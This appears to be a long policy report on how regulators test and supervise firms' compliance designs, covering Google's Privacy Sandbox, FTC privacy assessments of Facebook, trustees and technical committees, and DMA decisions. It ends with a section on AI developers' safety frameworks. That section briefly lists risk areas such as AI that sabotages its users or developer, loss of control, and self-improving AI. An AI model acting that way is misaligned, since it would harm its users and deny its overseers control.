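The later version of the study, described in Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*, estimates the loss without cookies at about 35%, and about 66% in the EU. It still finds that the tools recovered only about 4% of that loss. The researchers were independent of Google but not of the industry, since their data came from Raptive, an advertising company that had publicly called the tools inadequate, and an industry group, the Center for Industry Self-Regulation, helped fund the work.

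Twenty-five businesses sent the CMA reports, and ten of them gave comparable figures for revenue per ad shown. All ten found a fall, ranging from around 20% to around 50%, with a median of 30%. The estimates vary a lot, but the testers had different interests and used different methods, so they are unlikely to all be wrong about the direction.

The CMA also wanted to know whether Google would suffer less than its competitors. Google could test this more simply, without separate groups. It counted the same sales twice, once with cookies and once with its new measurement tool, and compared the totals. The new tool was wrong by more than 20% for 15% of campaigns on Google Search and 25% on YouTube. For ads on other companies' websites, it was wrong by that much for 56% and 66% of campaigns on two of the Google products tested. If advertisers can measure their results better on Google's own sites,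 they have a reason to move their money there, which was one of the CMA's main worries. The advantage was clearest for Search, while YouTube's estimated loss of revenue was similar to that of some companies selling ads on other websites.

### Why the estimates are rough

The test covered a tiny share of a connected market, which distorted the results in several ways. For example, advertisers could move money between the groups of browsers being compared. Suppose two groups each attract $100 of advertising, and advertisers move $10 from browsers with Google's tools to browsers with cookies. This creates a $20 gap between the groups, although total spending has not changed. If Google removed cookies everywhere, advertisers could not shift money in this way.

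Some testers prevented this by spending the same amount on each group. But publishers' revenue comes from what advertisers spend, so equal spending hides any loss of that revenue. The CMA did not think it could remove all bias from this source without a much more disruptive experiment.

Low participation probably made the tools look worse than they would in general use. Companies had to rebuild parts of their systems to bid with the tools, and many did not bother for such a small share of browsers. Google expected results to improve as more companies joined, and Kobayashi and colleagues also thought low adoption by sellers might explain the tools' weak performance.

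Adoption did not keep growing, which weakens that argument. In *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites every week and found that use of the tools had stalled well before Google announced that it would retire them. Only a handful of companies used most of the tools. During the study period, companies already had good reason to doubt that Google would ever remove cookies, so the study cannot show how many would have adopted the tools if forced to.

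### Google drops the plan

Google published its first results on the same day it announced that it would no longer remove third-party cookies. Instead, Chrome would ask people whether to keep them. In April 2025 Google dropped that plan too. In May it asked the CMA to release it from the commitments, and in June the CMA consulted on doing so.

All fifteen responses opposed the release. Companies feared that Google would change its mind again or restrict tracking in some other way, and complained that they still knew too little about its plans. The CMA answered that its concerns had depended on the removal of cookies, and that it had no evidence Google was planning anything similar. It released the commitments on 17 October 2025. The same day, Google said it would retire most of the main tools, including Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting.

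The CMA's reasoning is sound up to a point, since it would be odd to keep supervising a plan that no longer exists. But the companies had a reasonable concern about timing, because Google had reversed its position twice in a year, and if it did so again, the CMA would have to start a new case.

The tests revealed the problem while it affected about 1% of browsers. If Google had removed cookies first and left others to measure the damage, publishers might have lost nearly a third of their advertising revenue from Chrome before a regulator could act. The tests may also have helped stop a bad design. The Boston University researchers write that their findings and other studies informed Google's decision, though they are not neutral judges of their own work's importance.

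The CMA never had to decide how large a loss was acceptable. The experiments also did not measure privacy, which was the reason for the plan. The CMA intended to judge privacy, the effect on users and the technical difficulty by other means. In the end, competitors kept using cookies to track people in Chrome.

### Planning a test

A regulator who wants to repeat the exercise should first write down what the design is for. Supporters and critics of Google's 2013 offer on search results disagreed about its purpose, so testing whether people understood the labels would not have settled their argument.

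The next step is to choose one main outcome and a pass mark, and to publish both before the test begins. The criteria in Google's commitments listed relevant outcomes, such as publishers' ability to earn revenue, but contained no numbers. Criteo refers to a Google goal that publishers should lose no more than 5%. If that had been the official pass mark, the tools would have failed in all ten comparable reports. Without a pass mark, Google could describe its results as significant progress while Criteo could call the tools a failure.

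Using many outcomes also increases the risk of a false alarm. The CMA's 2023 guidance suggested nine. If each has a 5% chance of appearing to change when the design has had no effect, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one will appear to change (1 − 0.95⁹). A firm that chooses its main outcome after seeing the results can pick that one. The regulator should still collect the other measures, because they reveal side effects such as slow pages, but a main outcome chosen in advance should decide the result.

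A regulator that sets a pass mark before anyone has tried the design may not know what is achievable. It can run a small pilot first, then set the mark before the main test.

Someone other than the firm should then decide who gets which version and receive the raw data. This was only partly true of the Privacy Sandbox. Only Google could assign Chrome browsers to groups, so the CMA asked for evidence that the groups were alike, for example in their share of UK browsers and the time people spent browsing. Other companies collected their own results from the same groups, which made it much harder for Google to give a misleading picture.

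Competitors also have a stake in the test and may want the design to fail. The advertisers who volunteer may be the ones who expect to lose most. Excluding either group would be a mistake because they often know the market best. A better safeguard is to have people with opposing interests measure the same outcome and publish their methods. An independent statistician could keep the list of who is in each test group, and the regulator could fix the end date in advance so that nobody can stop the test when the results look good.

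A regulator should test the firm's design against both the old arrangement and the best alternative anyone can suggest. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of people choose a competitor's service under the old design, 4% under the firm's new one, and 9% under a version drafted by competitors. The firm can truthfully report that it has doubled the share, but nobody will know it could have done far better unless someone tests the competitors' version.

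One weakness of the Privacy Sandbox tests was that few companies reported on alternatives to Google's tools, although the CMA had invited them to try some. One publisher found that adding other ways of identifying users reduced its loss of revenue by about nine percentage points in the typical country. The sample was small and the added methods may have been worse for privacy, but the result suggests that publishers could have had better tools than Google's.

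Finally, the regulator should repeat the test. The figures in Google's first advertising test covered only six weeks, before most other companies had started. Short tests can miss slow effects, such as the gradual growth in Firefox's use on Android. A design that works at launch may also stop working, as Microsoft's browser screen did for some users in 2011. One solution is to keep a small group of users on the old design permanently and compare them with everyone else. Those users miss the benefits of the remedy, so the group should be no larger than necessary.

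### How many people does a test need?

Two groups will rarely give exactly the same result, even if they see exactly the same screen. A test has to be large enough to tell a real effect from this random variation. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone picks a competitor's browser, a common rule of thumb is:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, *p* is the average share who pick a competitor in the two groups, and *δ* is the difference that the regulator wants to detect. If a new screen raises that share from 5% to 6%, *p* is 5.5% and *δ* is one percentage point:

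16 × 0.055 × 0.945 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 8,300

The number 16 comes from the conventions that a test should have only a 5% chance of finding an effect that does not exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. To meet both, the sample must be large enough that the real difference is about 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one test to another. The standard error is √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n). Setting *δ* equal to 2.8 times this and solving for *n* gives 15.7 as the multiplier, which people usually round up to 16.

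| Rise in the share who pick a competitor | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | About 140 |
| 5% to 7% | About 2,300 |
| 5% to 6% | About 8,300 |
| 5% to 5.5% | About 31,800 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires almost four times as many people. With a group of 149, like the one that Allcott and colleagues guided through their search settings, a regulator could reliably detect only a very large change. Two groups of 8,300 would make up less than 0.2% of ten million users, so a big platform can hardly argue that a proper test of a choice screen would disrupt its business.

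Changes in rare outcomes are harder to detect. If one ad in a thousand leads to a sale, detecting a 10% fall in sales takes about 1.5 million ads in each group. It takes even more if the same people see many of the ads, because one person's responses to different ads are not independent. Several companies that tested the Privacy Sandbox ran into this problem, and in two cases the CMA could rely on little more than the direction of the result.

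A small test can favour a firm that has to show its new design does no harm. Suppose the firm tests the design on 500 people, finds no statistically significant difference, and reports that the design is safe. With so few people, the test would probably have missed a serious problem. The regulator should not accept "no significant difference" until the firm says how large an effect would have to be for the test to detect it.

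If the pass mark is a rise of one percentage point, a test that measures exactly that rise with 8,300 people in each group is inconclusive, because the true rise could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. The regulator should decide beforehand whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass or a fail. Under the DMA the gatekeeper has to demonstrate that it complies, so it seems fair to require the whole range to lie above the pass mark. The firm can narrow the range by testing more people.

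### When no experiment is possible

A regulator often starts testing after the firm has given everyone the new design, but it can still compare countries. In an invented example, competitors' share rises from 5% to 9% in a country with a remedy, and from 5% to 7% in a similar country without one. The remedy's effect is then about two percentage points, not four, because the other two would probably have happened anyway.

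This comparison only works if the two countries would have changed in the same way without the remedy. The regulator can check whether they did so in the years before it, but something else may change when the remedy is introduced, as happened in Turkey and Russia.

Comparing a single country before and after a remedy is weaker still, because markets change for many reasons. The comparison is more convincing if the change is sudden and comes soon after the remedy, as Firefox's rise on Apple's devices did.

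A regulator can test many designs by using them. In a test purchase, an inspector follows a link out of an app, buys something, and records each screen, each warning and the final price. Comparing this with a purchase inside the app shows how much harder the firm has made it to buy elsewhere. Test purchases are cheap and produce evidence that a court can understand. However, they don't show how many customers give up along the way, and an inspector who knows what to look for may finish a purchase that an ordinary customer would abandon.

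Software can repeat such checks on thousands of websites. Most of the figures on cookie banners come from these automated audits, and Grib and colleagues used one to record which websites called on Google's tools. An audit works well for checking whether a design is present and does what the firm claims, for example whether a site stops tracking people who refuse. It works less well on pages behind a login, and it does not measure how real people respond. A firm might also detect the software and show it a better version of the design, so auditors should check some results by hand.

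A regulator can use simulations to answer technical questions. In 2022 the CMA suggested using them to test the speed of Google's tools and the accuracy of their reports, because engineers can measure these without waiting for real advertisers to change their behaviour. Simulations are less useful when the answer depends on what people will choose.

Internal documents are another kind of evidence, as Apple's revenue estimates were in the Epic case. Large platforms constantly run experiments, so the most useful document may be the results of a test the firm has already done. For example, a regulator could ask Google for the full results of its tests of the new European search pages, including the results for any designs it rejected.

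Documents also have limits, because they record what employees believed, and those beliefs may be wrong. A forecast that a design will fail is strong evidence against a firm that claims to be trying its best, but a forecast that it will succeed is much weaker evidence in the firm's favor.

### Getting the data

The Privacy Sandbox tests went ahead because Google had agreed to them. Other companies took part voluntarily, some with grants from Google. The CMA now has more power over the largest firms. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can order a firm with strategic market status to carry out a specified test and to change how it treats some of its users for the test. It could, for example, order Apple to show different versions of a screen to randomly chosen iPhone owners.

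With an order like this, a regulator would not have to bargain over whether a test happens. In the cookies case, the CMA could have made Google divide browsers into groups, but it would still have depended on hundreds of advertising companies to invest in the new tools and bid as they would in a real market. The power best suits designs whose effect depends mainly on the firm and its users, such as choice screens, warnings and consent flows.

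The European Commission relies heavily on the reports in which gatekeepers explain how they comply with the DMA. Feasey and colleagues found that the public versions contain little evidence of how people have responded. A typical report can show that a firm has implemented a screen, who sees it and in what order it lists the options, but not whether it has made a difference.

A useful report on a choice screen would include the number of people who saw each version, what they picked, and how many were still using it three months later, along with comparable figures for a group that did not see the screen. Without that comparison, a total such as the 84 million downloads through Microsoft's browser screen does not show how many people would have downloaded those browsers anyway.

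If gatekeepers object that some of this data is commercially sensitive, they could give the full data to the Commission and publish a summary, as they already do with other business secrets. They could also object to the cost, but they routinely compare versions of their own products, and a choice screen is much easier to test than a replacement for cookies.

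## Who checks the firm's design, and who can rewrite it?

Data about a design helps only if someone competent examines it and someone can act on the result. Regulators and courts have tried four arrangements, which differ in who picks the checker, who pays, and what happens when the checker finds a problem.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may see | What it can force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
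| Outside assessor (Facebook's privacy programme) | Facebook, with the regulator's approval | Facebook | Evidence about the programme | Nothing, but the regulator can open a case |
| Monitoring trustee (EU commitments) | The firm proposes, the Commission approves | The firm | Whatever the commitments allow | Nothing, but the Commission can fine the firm |
| Technical committee (Microsoft in the US) | Each side picks one member, and those two pick a third | Microsoft | Source code, documents and staff | Nothing, but the government can return to court |
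| Regulator that writes the design (DMA) | The law | The public | Whatever it can demand from the gatekeeper | A binding design |

### Assessors hired by the firm

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. Its order required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outside professional assess the program every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC for the assessments.

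Facebook (2015) told the FTC that its programme consisted of nine "assertions", or statements by management about what the programme achieves, and 61 supporting controls, including staff training and security checks. PwC tested whether the controls worked.

In 2014 and 2015, a quiz app collected data about Facebook users and their friends, 87 million people in all, for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook knew about this in 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. Yet PwC's assessment of the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018) obtained a redacted copy of the assessment through a public records request.

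PwC added that its conclusion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", meaning that it had checked that Facebook was running the programme Facebook described. PwC could have done that competently without learning what outside apps did with people's data.

FTC staff had doubts about the scope of the assessments well before the scandal. In June 2015 they asked for details of how PwC had covered the companies Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client", to forward to the FTC, but offered to speak to the agency directly. PwC had left out businesses that Facebook owned but that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. Emails released to EPIC (2018) show that the staff raised similar concerns about the 2017 assessment.

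Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explained why such assessments find so little. Facebook and Google both chose an attestation, a type of audit in which management states what it does and the auditor looks for evidence that the statement is true. Management also picks the criteria. Google's assessor checked seven points, such as whether the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. A security expert whom Gray quotes compared earning a similar certificate to clearing a high-jump bar that the jumper has designed.

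According to another expert, an assessor might confirm that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a real audit would include trying to set up an account with a weak one. Gray pointed out that the FTC's privacy cases usually concern problems a company has overlooked, and an assessor who starts from management's own description will rarely find them.

Gray thought the FTC could keep using attestations, which would closely resemble full audits if their criteria were detailed enough. The FTC could require assessors to examine each major product separately, trace where people's data goes, and report directly to the agency. It could also have made more use of its existing powers, since companies under these orders must keep the relevant documents and answer its questions within ten days.

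### A stricter assessor, and a dispute over the order

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. It still had to hire an assessor, but the FTC now required the assessor to gather and test evidence independently, not to rely primarily on what management said. The assessor also had to report every quarter to a new privacy committee of Facebook's board. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to personally certify compliance and could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

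The first assessment under the new terms was much more critical. The consulting firm Protiviti reviewed the six months to April 2021 and wrote a 230-page report. Swift (2021) reports in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* that Protiviti found the foundations in place but "substantial additional work" necessary. Protti (2021), in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, replied for Facebook that this was to be expected of a complex programme at an early stage.

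That reply is reasonable, and it makes the two assessments hard to compare. Protiviti examined a programme that Facebook had just rebuilt, so it would probably have found gaps under the old rules too. But PwC's conclusion depended on a description written by management, whereas Protiviti used principles from NIST, the US standards agency. The public cannot judge how serious the gaps were, because Facebook and the FTC blacked out the details.

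In May 2023 the FTC used the assessor's findings to argue that Meta, formerly Facebook, had broken the new order as well. WSGR Data Advisor (2023) reported that FTC staff thought the gaps in Meta's privacy programme posed "substantial risks to the public". The FTC proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also proposed to bar Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps.

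That last change would have turned the assessor from a reviewer into someone who could block a launch, giving Meta a strong reason to fix problems quickly. But it would also have given a private consultant, paid by Meta, power over products that billions of people use. The consultant would have faced pressure from Meta to approve products and risked blame for approving too much.

Meta has so far kept the FTC from imposing any of this by arguing that only the federal court that approved the settlement can change it. The trial judge disagreed, but an appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025 (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). The government answers that Meta signed knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt*, 2026). In November 2026, three and a half years after the FTC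 acted on the assessor's findings, the two sides were still arguing the point at a hearing before the trial judge (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

A state court has acted without an assessor. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about its privacy practices, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

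### Trustees, and what a regulator cannot delegate

The firm also pays a monitoring trustee, but the trustee works for the regulator. In a typical EU commitment case, the trustee reads documents and hears complaints from competitors. The firm proposes candidates with no conflict of interest, and the Commission approves one. A professional trustee who wants more of this work therefore has to satisfy both firms and the Commission, whereas an assessor in PwC's position mainly has to satisfy the client.

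Microsoft's case shows how useful a trustee can be. In 2004, the Commission ordered Microsoft to share technical information with competitors and to pay for a trustee with access to the company's staff, premises and source code. In 2005, it appointed Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist, from a list Microsoft had proposed. Barrett reported that December that programmers could not use Microsoft's documentation for its intended purpose. The following July, the Commission imposed a penalty of €280.5 million because the documents were still inadequate.

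But in September 2007 the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision that created the trustee. The Commission may take advice from outside experts, but it may not hand its investigative powers to someone who acts independently of it. Nor did the law allow it to make Microsoft pay for monitoring its compliance with a prohibition decision. Commitments are different because the firm agrees to the trustee as part of its offer.

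The ruling protects firms from an investigator with open-ended access. Oddly, it also means that a firm that negotiates may end up with closer supervision than one that loses its case. In 2009 the Commission replaced Microsoft's trustee with technical consultants it called on as needed. The DMA now lets the Commission appoint outside experts and auditors to help monitor gatekeepers.

### Committees of engineers

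The United States handled a similar problem at Microsoft differently. A November 2002 court judgment required the company to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange information with servers. It also set up a technical committee of three software experts. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, which could hire staff, interview Microsoft's employees and study its source code.

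The committee tested the protocol documents by having engineers try to write working software from them. The engineers logged each error or omission they found, and the parties regularly reported to the court how many remained. This tests the documents much better than reading them to see whether they look thorough. It is also close to what Gray wanted from a privacy audit, because the checkers tried to use the product themselves.

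The faults were so extensive that in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documents and to extend this part of the judgment by two years. The court later extended it again. The judgment was supposed to last five years but lasted eight and a half, ending in May 2011. Microsoft paid no fine in the United States for the bad documents, so the main consequence of delay was longer supervision.

Unusually, the judgment barred the government from using the committee's findings as evidence in court and barred committee members from testifying, to encourage Microsoft to be open with them. If Microsoft had refused to cooperate, the government would have had to prove the faults again with its own experts. The Commission, by contrast, could rely on Barrett's reports when it penalised the company.

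American judges have returned to technical committees in two cases against Google. In the search monopoly case, Judge Amit Mehta declined in September 2025 to make Google sell Chrome, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The final judgment creates a technical committee with expertise in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence, behavioural science and privacy. Its members can examine Google's source code and algorithms under a duty of confidentiality, and must not have worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months. Google appealed in January 2026. The EU settled its own rules on search data that July, and Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* later described the American courts as still working on similar remedies. In the advertising case, the judge ordered a committee in September 2026.

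Both committees will have a harder job than Microsoft's did. An engineer can show that a protocol document is wrong by writing a program that follows it and fails. But experts may disagree about whether a set of search data is rich enough to help competitors and still protects the people who typed the searches, because that is partly a matter of judgment.

### The regulator as designer

In March 2025, the European Commission wrote a compliance design itself for the first time under the DMA, in two specification decisions on how Apple must open the iPhone to other companies' products. One kept Apple's request process but required better documentation for developers and a more predictable timetable. The other bypassed that process for nine features used mainly by devices such as watches and headphones, and specified what Apple must provide and when.

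The Commission intervened much more deeply in how Google shares search data. The DMA requires Google to give competing search engines anonymised data about what people search for and click on. Google opened a licensing programme the day before the duty took effect in March 2024. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), the programme included a search query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months.

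Google removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries from the search data it offered, and hardly any competitors took up the offer, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data. The share of all searches removed can be lower, because popular queries occur many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 out of 1,000 searches use the same 20 phrases and the other 400 are all different. Removing those 400 eliminates about 95% of the unique queries but only 40% of the searches.

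The missing queries are still the ones a small search engine needs most. It can learn from its own users what people want when they search for a famous football club, but only a very large search engine sees enough unusual queries to learn from them.

The July 2026 decision changed nearly every part of Google's offer:

| Feature | Google's programme | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual queries | Included only if 30 users typed the same words | Included unless they contain rare terms or are unusually long |
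| AI chatbots that search the web | Excluded | Included |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days, and otherwise as close as feasible to Google's own delay |
| Location of the user | Country | Smaller region |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years |
| Price | Based on the data's value | Based on the cost of sharing it |

The Commission also designed the privacy protection. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' searches with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified one woman by reading all the searches under her number. To prevent this, Google must remove anything that would link one person's searches to each other. It must then delete queries containing details such as full names, street addresses or passwords. Finally, every user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.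 This threshold is not necessarily stricter than Google's 30, because it counts the people who could have typed a query rather than those who did.

Contracts address the remaining risk by requiring competitors to keep the data separate from their other data and forbidding them to try to identify anyone or use the data to train general-purpose AI models. An independent auditor must approve their safeguards before they receive any data, again within six months, and then every year. The Commission therefore also relies on outside auditors, in this case to check the companies that benefit from the remedy.

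The European Commission also ordered changes to Android on the same day. These cover 11 features, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services. For example, Search Engine Land reports that people will be able to start a competing AI assistant by voice and have it carry out tasks in apps.

### Can a regulator design better than the firm?

Google warned when the proceedings began that further rules could compromise users' privacy and security. The concern is serious, because nobody can take back personal data once it has leaked. The Commission can later loosen rules that prove too strict, but the harm from rules that are too loose may be permanent. That is a reason to start cautiously, but it does not justify Google's version, which protected privacy largely by removing what made the data useful.

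Google's motives can't be inferred from its design, because removing each query protected its users and also protected Google from competition. Outside researchers can help by testing whether people can be identified in the finished data. The Commission and Google ran several rounds of testing before the decision. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen them if independent tests find a weakness.

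Apple complained that the European Commission's decisions wrapped it in red tape and made it give away new features to companies that do not face the same rules. It challenged the decisions in court. It has also withheld some features from EU customers, including one for controlling an iPhone from a Mac, and blames the DMA. A regulator that specifies a design can therefore make the product worse for some people, at least for a time, though it is hard to tell how much of the withholding the rules make necessary and how much is Apple's choice.

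A third objection is that officials know less than the firm's engineers. The search decision suggests that they can learn, but only with a great deal of work. The Commission had to study Google's internal systems, hire privacy experts and consult the public on a draft. Outsiders broadly supported the draft, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) describes it as a possible model for other countries. But the decision runs to more than 300 pages and covers only one duty of one gatekeeper, and the Commission could not do this much work for every duty of every gatekeeper.

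The Commission met the law's six-month deadline for both Google decisions, but it opened the proceedings only after about two years of talks with the company. Google does not have to finalise its price for the search data until January 2027, almost three years after its duty to share the data began, and the Android changes are due to start in July 2027. A specification decision carries no fine because the Commission is not investigating a breach when it issues one, as the European Commission (2026) explained. Google therefore paid no fine for the years in which its first programme attracted almost no one, though it can be fined if it now departs from the measures.

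A gatekeeper can also ask the Commission to specify a duty. None had done so by April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), even though gatekeepers often complain that the rules are unclear. They may have good reasons not to ask, since the Commission can refuse, the result may be stricter than they would like, and some of them think the procedure gives them too little chance to defend themselves. Even so, Google never used this procedure, which weakens its argument that it could not find out how to stop favouring its own services in search.

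### What the Commission concluded after two years

The staff paper accompanied the European Commission's first review of the DMA, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, published on 28 April 2026. The review found that the law had made digital markets fairer and did not need amending. More than 40 companies, most of them small, had begun using the new ways to transfer people's data between services. New app stores had opened, and other messaging services could connect to WhatsApp.

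The staff paper also has some of the best evidence that consent screens can work. For some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refused to let the company combine their personal data, and in some cases up to 90% did. So many people would probably not have refused if refusing were very difficult, though the figures do not show that every screen was neutral.

The Commission wrote little about delay in its review, but acknowledged that some gatekeepers had taken approaches that "may delay or limit effective implementation". It also recognised that a gatekeeper's design choices could make compliance measures "unnecessarily cumbersome" and discourage people from trying alternatives. The DMA forbids gatekeepers to circumvent their duties, including through the design of their screens. The Commission promised to watch for such circumvention and to use evidence of how people behave. Many of the companies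 and groups it consulted were blunter, and complained of malicious compliance or of compliance in form only.

The Commission's own cases were also slow. By the time of the review, it had opened seven non-compliance investigations. Two had ended in fines, and one had closed after Apple changed its design. Of the four still open, three had passed the 12-month target, and two of those had been running for 25 months. Some respondents asked for binding deadlines and higher fines, but the Commission decided the existing rules were adequate.

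The Commission was reviewing its own work, so it had reason to blame neither the law nor its enforcement. In *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi agreed that the law had great potential but blamed weak enforcement and political interference. The Commission did accept one common criticism, that outsiders learn too little about what gatekeepers change after private talks with it. It plans to improve the compliance reports and share more about those talks, which would let competitors and researchers do more of the checking.

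## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept to it?

Gatekeepers choose how to meet duties that the DMA imposes. AI developers began with more freedom because they also wrote the duties themselves, in their frontier safety frameworks. They have kept many of these promises, some of which required real sacrifices. But they have weakened the most important one, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe. American state laws mostly hold developers to whatever they choose to write in their frameworks.

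Anthropic published the first AI safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May 2024, companies at a summit in Seoul promised governments that they would each write one. Twelve had done so by late 2025.

### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Three of them cover most of the leading models: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). These are the versions in force in December 2026:

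| Part | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that sabotages its users or developer, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and automated AI research |
| Thresholds | A written description for each risk | "High" and "Critical" | "Critical" levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas |
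| Tests | Anthropic chooses them | OpenAI chooses them | Google DeepMind chooses them |
| Safeguards | A company plan, plus stricter advice for the whole industry | At High, before release; at Critical, during development too | Security against theft and limits on misuse |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal review bodies |
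| Who can amend it | The board, after consulting a trust | Company leaders, advised by the same group | The company |

The developer alone makes almost every choice in this table. The main exception is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the company's board. It can demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewer needs the trust's approval.

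A developer's choice of which risks to cover has large effects. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in 2026 because a model had become so good at hacking, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework.

A threshold can also be very hard to measure. Anthropic considers AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or if Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a major reason. To see what doubling means, suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate of progress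 means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

The increase is therefore 81-fold, not 18-fold. Applying the test requires an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, and most of the data for that estimate is available only to the developer. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and says it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic specified its tests in advance until October 2024, when it dropped the practice, arguing that a fixed test can miss new dangers or raise false alarms. It now has to make a case that a model is safe enough. This is probably better science, since models improve so quickly that tests go out of date. But outsiders can check a score against a pass mark much more easily than they can assess a long argument.

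Anthropic can amend its policy without advance notice, because it only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026. A firm under an EU commitment decision cannot rewrite its own terms this way.

### The promise to stop

The first version of Anthropic's policy contained a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. GovAI is a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have changed their wording too:

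| Developer | First version | Version in force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors, and otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
| OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is medium or lower; develop it further only if that risk is high or lower | Release a High model, or develop a Critical one, only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
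| Google DeepMind | Put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps such as more precise tests | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

Anthropic says the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't.

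Anthropic also wrote that its previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is not quite accurate, because in a footnote to the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* the company had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, but Anthropic has not yet done so itself. Neither case covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, when a promise to stop would be most useful but would also put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

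In 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and say publicly that it is relaxing the requirements, and it must stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise wrote in the second version of its framework that it might not adopt some measures unless other developers did.

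If every developer's safeguards depend on everyone else's, one reckless company can weaken them all. The developers' best reply is that they would not have kept an unconditional promise either. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure helps the public by withdrawing it early, because governments can then stop relying on it. But Anthropic withdrew its promise before the situation it feared had arisen, as it acknowledges in the policy.

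Not every revision weakened the frameworks. Anthropic dropped some promises about outcomes but added promises to disclose more, including a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks and clearer requirements for safeguards. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version better organised and much better on the danger of a model misbehaving inside the company. But the critic also called it "not much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

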